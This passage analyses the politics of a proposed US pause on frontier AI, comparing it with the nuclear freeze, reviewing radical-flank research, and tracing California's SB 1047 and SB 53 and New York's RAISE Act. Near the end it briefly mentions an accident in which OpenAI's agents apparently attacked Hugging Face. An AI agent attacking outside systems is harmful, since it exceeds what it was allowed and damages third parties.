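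The freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop, but opponents argued successfully that a freeze favored the Soviet Union. The Sanders–Casar pause would begin in the United States before any agreement with China, so it is more vulnerable to the argument that it favors a rival. Its best available coalition is also narrower than the ones that passed the freeze and the cloning bans in the House.

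### Irreplaceable and the new freeze campaign

Irreplaceable, an advocacy group founded in August 2026, takes the nuclear freeze as its model. Around December 1 it launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, AP reports. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, says the halt would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation. Some politicians want to let AI companies proceed freely, and he expects their position to "break dramatically".

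The group originally asked for "a say, a stake, a slowdown", and defined the slowdown as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks (Irreplaceable). By October its slogan was "Freeze AI Now". The new demand is easier to explain, which was one of Forsberg's main advantages, but it covers far more systems.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a slower timetable than the slogan suggests. The group wants to build a coalition in 2027, press candidates to commit themselves in 2028, and win legislation from a new president and Congress in 2029, with binding rules in place by January 2030. This schedule does not depend on Trump's signature, but it gives companies several years to develop the systems the group fears. It could also repeat the experience of 1984 if only Democrats make the commitment and their candidate loses.

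The AI campaign has been less successful at matching the nuclear freeze's broad membership. Retired admirals, labor unions and advocates of balanced budgets joined the nuclear campaign, and Maar calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for an October 20 protest. They include National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March, but no church or prominent conservative organization. Irreplaceable plans to recruit faith leaders. The religious conservatives who object to building a successor to humanity are obvious people to approach first, but they may be reluctant to join a coalition that also campaigns on climate and immigration.

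Opponents have already questioned whether the movement is genuine. *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile article from the cryptocurrency news site Protos, reports that Irreplaceable offered organizers $2,000 a week, had not disclosed its donors, and shared a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Paid organizers are common in politics and don't show that participants are insincere. Reagan similarly called the nuclear freeze campaign a Soviet plot, although the FBI and CIA found no evidence of one. Local referendums helped the freeze campaign answer such attacks by showing that ordinary voters supported it. Irreplaceable has polls and partner organizations, but no comparable record of votes on halting AI.

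A nonbinding resolution may be the part of the nuclear freeze strategy that Irreplaceable could copy soonest. In 2027, House Democrats could pass one calling for a mutual, verifiable pause with China without Republican votes. Trump couldn't veto a concurrent resolution, because it wouldn't go to him. A resolution wouldn't stop any training runs, though, and members could support it and still vote against a binding pause, much as the House backed the freeze and then funded the MX missile.

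## What being seen as radical does to a bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could change the prospects of milder AI bills even if it never gets a vote. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a more extreme group or demand raises or lowers support for moderates. Herbert Haines, who coined the term in 1984, used it to explain why mainstream civil rights organizations raised more money as other Black activists became more militant. Many supporters of an AI pause hope for a similar benefit. Some AI safety advocates fear that a pause campaign will instead make politicians suspicious of audits and testing too.

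### Contrast, contamination and bargaining

People judge a proposal partly by comparing it with the alternatives. A yearly audit looks modest next to a bill that would halt training and could send executives to prison. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. If it applies to AI policy, people who have heard of the pause bill should support audits more than people who haven't.

Contamination works in the opposite direction. Opponents of audits can call them a first step toward a ban, or point out that some of the same people support both. If contamination occurs, people who have heard of the pause bill should be less likely to support audits, especially where opponents publicize the connection.

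In bargaining, AI companies and their allies accept audits because they fear a stricter measure, even if their opinion of audits hasn't changed. They are therefore likely to make concessions when such a measure has a real chance of passing, and to stop when that chance disappears.

The spatial model, with its scale from no restriction (0) to a permanent ban (10), shows roughly how likely a pause must be before a company should accept a milder law. A company that prefers 0 loses 3 units if it accepts an audit bill at 3. If blocking that bill leaves a probability p of a pause at 8, the company can expect to lose 8p units, so it should accept audits only if p is above 37.5%. For a transparency law at 1, the threshold is 12.5%. This assumes that accepting the milder law ends the threat of a pause. If it doesn't, the company has less reason to make a deal.

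Bargaining over a pause depends on a credible threat that it will become law. The chance of that while Trump is president seems to be much less than 12.5%, so bargaining should produce little in Congress before 2029. Contrast and contamination can still occur because they require only publicity, which the Sanders–Casar bill has had.

### The civil rights movement

Haines's main evidence, published in a 1988 book, was how much seven civil rights organizations received from outside donors between 1952 and 1970. The organizations ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, while that of SNCC and another radical group, the Congress of Racial Equality, fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase donations to the moderates.

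Morgan (1990) points out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46% of Haines's income figures are estimates or missing. Haines also credits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable, but neither group is among the seven whose income he measured. Even complete figures would leave the cause uncertain. Donors may have given more to moderate groups because those groups were winning court cases, or because television showed police attacking peaceful marchers.

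Haines also saw signs of bargaining. In Morgan's summary, Haines argued that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be rejecting gradual change. Both laws met demands that moderate organizations had made for years. This fits the theory, but the movement then also had a sympathetic president and large congressional majorities, which supporters of an AI pause currently lack.

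Moderates can influence which effect they get. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) describe research showing that moderates in the Texas women's movement gained access to political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises climate groups to do nearly the opposite and emphasize the grievances they share with radicals, so that both benefit from the attention. Distancing seems more useful to a member of Congress who needs Republican votes, while emphasizing shared grievances seems more useful to an organization trying to recruit supporters.

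### Experiments on radical groups and radical policies

Most movements with radical demands also have some members who use radical tactics, which makes it hard to tell which of the two affects moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) separated their effects in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about an activist group whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied independently, and then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone.

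The experiment on climate change varied the first group's agenda and tactics. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to act on its behalf from 48.9 to 53.1. The radical agenda had no significant effect on any measure of opinion about the moderate group.

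An experiment on animal rights produced similar results. After reading about a radical group that wanted to end all human use of animals, people identified slightly more with the moderate group but didn't support it significantly more. The demand reduced average support for the radical group from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger drop than when its members blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with animal blood. If the same is true of AI, a campaign for a pause could lose support without increasing support for audits.

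Simpson and colleagues suspect that people outside a movement pay more attention to what activists do than to their mission statements, which organizations write to make themselves look good. A bill is harder to dismiss because Congress could enact it. Their experiments may therefore underestimate how much a radical bill affects opinion.

Research on policies alone, without activists, gives more reason to expect contrast. In six survey experiments from 2017, adding an extreme option to a debate made the mainstream policy on the same side seem more centrist and increased support for it. Participants' own preferences didn't change. In the spatial model, this means voters saw the moderate bill as closer to their own position. The size of the effect varied, and some of the samples came from an online work platform where liberals are overrepresented.

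These experiments are the closest match to a debate in which voters hear about both a pause and an audit bill. They are less useful for predicting how members of Congress will vote. A member whose staff has read the audit bill knows what it requires, so a stricter bill is unlikely to change how radical the member thinks the audit bill is. The contrast could still help the audit bill by reassuring the member that voters will consider audits reasonable.

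Both lines of research also use study designs that favor contrast. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that showing two groups in quick succession makes people compare them. Their experiments also did not include an opponent claiming that the two groups were the same, as a political campaign might. Simpson and colleagues expect that such claims would weaken the benefit for moderates and could reverse it.

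### Evidence from climate protest

A much larger experiment in France found that extreme protests didn't raise support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested how 8,001 people reacted to four kinds of protest, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists. Extreme protests also lowered support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

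Smaller experiments suggest that radical protest may hurt only the activists' own standing. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two, one with 178 psychology students in Australia and the other with 511 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray-painted property. Reading about the blockade could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or its cause. With samples this small, they could easily have missed an effect that a study of 8,001 people would detect.

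In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted traffic and sporting events, blockaded the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed 1,415 people before and after the blockade. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

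The study had no comparison group that missed the protest. A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and people who followed the news closely may have heard more about the conference, the protesters and environmental groups. Social Change Lab thinks the conference explains why support for climate policies also rose, since that rise was not linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil. The protest may therefore have made people fonder of a moderate organization without making them more willing to support its policies, which would be of limited use to the sponsor of an audit bill.

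Just Stop Oil's full three-year campaign provides better evidence on contamination. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) combines opinion surveys with an analysis of British newspapers. Between March 2023 and March 2025, the Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots" in 32% of its articles that mentioned the group. The government and right-leaning newspapers also tried to connect the protesters to the Labour Party. Labour still promised to issue no new oil and gas licenses, the group's main demand, and won the 2024 election.

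Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil made new licenses a more prominent issue without turning the public or policymakers against the country's climate targets. They are less sure how it affected support for the climate movement. So association with a radical group didn't stop a party that was far ahead in the polls for other reasons. An American audit bill would have a much smaller margin. Even with the 56 Senate seats Democrats will hold from January 2027, it would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate.

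### What applies to a pause bill

Sanders and Casar are pursuing a radical demand by ordinary means. They wrote a pause bill, held press conferences and asked colleagues to sign on. Studies of blockades and vandalism are weak evidence about how people will react, although they would become relevant if activists started blockading data centers. The results on radical agendas and extreme policies are more relevant, and together they suggest that the Sanders–Casar bill might make audits look a little more moderate to voters but probably won't make voters more enthusiastic about the organizations that want audits.

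No published experiment appears to have tested a radical flank effect on AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a related study, found that learning about deceptive uses of AI in elections made people more supportive of stopping AI development completely. Among people who weren't given this information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported such a ban. The study doesn't show whether proposing a halt increases or reduces support for milder measures.

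Researchers could test this by asking three randomly assigned groups about the FRONTIER Act, the Obernolte–Trahan audit bill. The first group would read only about that bill, the second would read about the Sanders–Casar pause first, and the third would read about both and then see an advertisement calling audits the first step toward a ban. Comparing the first two groups would measure the contrast effect, and the third would show whether opponents could cancel it out with such an advertisement. Repeating the experiment with legislative staff would help because they influence votes more than most survey respondents do.

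### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California rejected a strict AI safety bill and then adopted a milder one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Neither would have paused AI development, but opponents attacked the first in much the same terms they now use against a pause.

SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. They couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

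OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. The startup investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people might misuse their software. The draft threatened perjury penalties, but only for lying to the state. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

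Some critics of California's SB 1047 dismissed the dangers it addressed as science fiction, and its backers made it easy to associate with more radical demands. One official sponsor was an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed that year's letter calling for a pause, supported the bill. But many objections from tech companies were about legal liability and open-source models, and the companies would probably have raised these even if nobody had proposed a pause.

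The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024, and the Assembly did so by about three to one in August, after Wiener had removed the perjury penalties and a proposed new agency. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't account for whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, though he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

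Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits, shutdowns or the withholding of dangerous models. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 therefore applied to SB 53 too. SB 53's lighter obligations and the weaker opposition to it explain his change of mind better than the bills' scope does.

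Timing probably helped too. After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built those ideas into SB 53. Newsom could then present the new law as the experts' recommendation rather than a second attempt at the bill he had rejected. By then the leading developers had also voluntarily published safety frameworks, so the law required little that they weren't already doing.

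Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Meta and OpenAI reacted mildly after Newsom signed it. But the effect of industry acceptance is hard to separate from the effect of moderation, since the companies accepted the bill largely because it required less than SB 1047. Wiener had also moderated SB 1047 in response to criticism, and Newsom still vetoed it. Concessions seem to have helped only when they removed legal responsibility for preventing a catastrophe, which the companies disliked most.

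SB 1047 may have helped its successor, a transparency law, by making it look modest to anyone who remembered the fight over liability and shutdowns. The evidence that SB 1047 also helped as a bargaining threat is weaker, because after the veto the companies had little reason to fear that California would adopt the stricter bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a better test of bargaining because the companies faced a strict bill that the legislature had already passed. In June 2025 the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed the state Senate 58–1 and the Assembly by about five to one. It would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

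Governor Kathy Hochul spent months negotiating changes to the RAISE Act. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature amends it early the next year, and Hochul used this practice to bring the act close to SB 53. Bores and Gounardes kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. They gave up the ban on dangerous releases, and the maximum fines fell by 90%. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, and the legislature passed the amendments in early 2026.

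| Feature | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | Up to 30% of the cost of the computing power for training | $1 million per violation | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
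| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025, enacted in early 2026 |

The New York legislature passed the stricter version almost unanimously, but Governor Hochul preferred a standard that the largest companies already had to meet under California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final law. Because it was similar to SB 53, it added little to their compliance costs, and it was better for them than the bill the legislature had passed. The strict bill would have become law if Hochul had signed it unchanged, so its weakening is good evidence of bargaining.

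Hochul repeated the pattern in 2026, when she ordered a milder data-center moratorium than the one the legislature had passed. In both cases, the strict measure needed only her signature to become law. The Sanders–Casar bill hasn't cleared any committee, so it gives companies much less reason to settle for audits.

Leading the Future kept attacking Bores even after Hochul weakened his law. Its donors may have wanted to discourage other state legislators, in which case a concession on one bill would have made no difference to them.

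### How data-center moratoriums became acceptable

In December 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to call for a national moratorium on data centers. Most Democrats reporters asked rejected the idea, according to Axios. By August 2026, candidates in both parties were calling for pauses in their states. Even politicians who still wouldn't support a moratorium had become more critical of data centers. The administration of Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, attacked "irresponsible" data centers, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker withdrew tax breaks for them. Both governors had previously courted the industry.

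Axios presents this as an example of how Sanders shapes the debate over AI. If his proposal caused the change, attitudes should have shifted after he spoke, mainly among Democrats, and the politicians who followed him should have adopted similar plans. If local anger caused it, opposition should have started earlier and appeared in both parties, and politicians should have focused on electricity, water and noise.

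Most of the evidence favors local anger as the explanation. Residents had been fighting data center projects for years before Sanders called for a national moratorium. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and more than 230 environmental organizations asked Congress for a national one about a week before Sanders did. By June 2026, communities in Missouri, North Carolina, Virginia and Rhode Island had complete or partial bans. Mollenkamp cites a Gallup poll from March, the month Sanders introduced his bill, in which 71% opposed an AI data center in their area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Few of those Republicans are likely to have taken that view because of Sanders.

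Hardly any of the candidates wanted a halt like the one in the Sanders bill, which would last until Congress passed an AI safety law. Mike Rogers's proposed moratorium would end after a year whatever Congress had done about AI, and Amy Acton called for a "conditional" one.

Sanders may still have had some influence. His call gave local campaigns a national ally and gave reporters a reason to ask every Democrat about it. A state legislator who proposed an 18-month pause in early 2026 could also describe it as mild compared with an indefinite national halt. These effects are plausible, but the same bills might have appeared without him. Researchers could compare places that had similar data-center proposals but where Sanders got different amounts of attention. If support grew as much where he got little attention as where he got a lot, he probably had little effect.

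The order of events matters in judging whether Sanders made other ideas popular. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April 2026, Mollenkamp reports, two months before Sanders proposed his, so his bill can't have prompted the suggestion. Hawley's willingness to pay for such a fund with taxes looks more like a flank effect, because it is the kind of milder alternative that a radical proposal is supposed to make attractive.

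The data-center case is encouraging for pause advocates in one respect, because an idea that most Democrats rejected entered mainstream politics in less than a year. But that happened because voters in many places had an immediate complaint that a moratorium would address. An AI pause doesn't yet have comparable pressure behind it, though an accident that hurt ordinary people might create it.

### Leicht's case against pause campaigns

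In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause campaign. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, wrote the piece a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the data-center moratorium. He expects their approach to fail and to make it harder to pass safety rules afterward.

He points out that the campaign's supporters come mostly from the populist left and right, and that proposals uniting politicians like Sanders and Hawley, such as caps on credit card interest, rarely become law. Moderates might also find it useful to condemn the pause, since a senator who wants to regulate AI could attack it to avoid being called anti-technology. In that case the radical proposal wouldn't persuade moderates to do more about AI risk.

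Leicht thinks the usual radical flank effect doesn't apply here because the radicals have no sympathetic moderates. In climate policy, a moderate who rejects an immediate end to fossil fuels may still want lower emissions. On AI, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea of a moratorium within hours. Leicht also expects politicians who borrow from the campaign to use its popular arguments about jobs but leave out catastrophic risk.

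Leicht is just as worried about partial success. He expects advocates focused on catastrophic risk to lose when the coalition negotiates details, because their issue has a smaller constituency than jobs or the environment. Politicians who want a victory before the presidential primaries would pass a domestic halt and leave the international treaty for later. AI development could then move to other countries, where American voters would have no control over it. Leicht would start with transparency and incident reporting, then build a market for independent assessments, and use what the assessors learn to design narrow rules.

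Some of his political predictions look weaker after the events of 2026. When Axios gave nearly 20 possible presidential candidates a chance to condemn Sanders's call for a halt, almost none did. Their silence may reflect fear of angry voters more than sympathy for a pause, but if attacking the pause were an easy way to look moderate, more of them would probably have done it.

Moderates who shared the campaign's concern about losing control of AI also appeared within three months. In June 2026, Trahan and Obernolte released a draft bill that would let the government suspend a developer over an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill addresses catastrophic risk, whereas Leicht expected moderates to borrow rhetoric about jobs. Obernolte's change is especially striking because in 2024 he opposed licensing frontier AI and dismissed fears of robots taking over. The draft came out before OpenAI's agents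 attacked Hugging Face, so that accident doesn't explain his change, and there is no evidence that Sanders caused it. Obernolte wanted to override state AI laws and needed to offer Democrats something in return.

Leicht's prediction about rhetoric fits the presidential candidates better. Most of those who answered Axios talked about electricity bills and unwanted construction. His doubts about the coalition have also held up, since no Republican is known to support the Sanders–Casar bill.

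The early setbacks of the FRONTIER Act don't seem to come from its being associated with a pause. Mollenkamp reports that its critics objected mainly to preemption, and they included Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI safety. Republican Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. If opponents had been using the pause to discredit audits, they would more likely have attacked the audits.

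### How pause advocates can answer

The best reply to Leicht is that the moderate strategy has already been fairly tested. Wiener weakened SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Bores accepted a much weaker RAISE Act, and the industry's super PAC still campaigned to defeat him. If opponents treat every binding rule as extreme, advocates gain little by asking for less, and a more radical demand at least gives them something to concede in negotiations.

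This reply is stronger on elections than on legislation, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have become law but no pause has. Still, it weakens Leicht's claim that a failed campaign leaves safety policy worse off. SB 1047 is the closest precedent for the failure he fears, and California passed a safety law a year after the veto. However, the industry learned to organize from the fight over SB 1047, and its donors later financed a national campaign to limit state AI laws. The veto may therefore have helped the next bill in California while making safety laws harder to pass elsewhere.

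Advocates also want to be ready for an accident. Leicht anticipates this argument, but replies that it doesn't justify choosing a policy he considers harmful. A bill that members have already read would be easier to pass in a crisis than one their staff had to write in a week. However, an accident is likely to win enough votes for audits before it wins enough for a pause, so supporters of audits would also benefit from having a bill ready.

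Pause advocates also argue that politicians make bigger concessions when voters demand action. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Social Change Lab's researchers describe social movements as "particularly well-suited to respond" to fast and unpredictable AI development. *Go Mobilize*, written in 2023, looks for lessons in the European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. The European Union approved no new modified crops for several years after those protests began. But European governments could impose that halt simply by withholding approvals, whereas American companies need no federal approval to train a model.

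The campaign's focus on extinction risk may limit how many people it can mobilize. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomized trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction scored only 14 out of 100 and did the least to make people willing to act. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on that risk, drew around 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February. Pause advocates could probably recruit more people by switching to jobs or electricity bills, but, as Leicht predicts, those supporters might accept a law that did nothing about extinction.

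Leicht's argument is unlikely to persuade advocates who believe that audits can't prevent a catastrophe. In their view, asking only for audits would mislead the public about the danger, even if audits are much easier to pass. The argument matters more to people who expect audits to reduce the risk substantially, because they would lose something valuable if a pause campaign made audits harder to pass.
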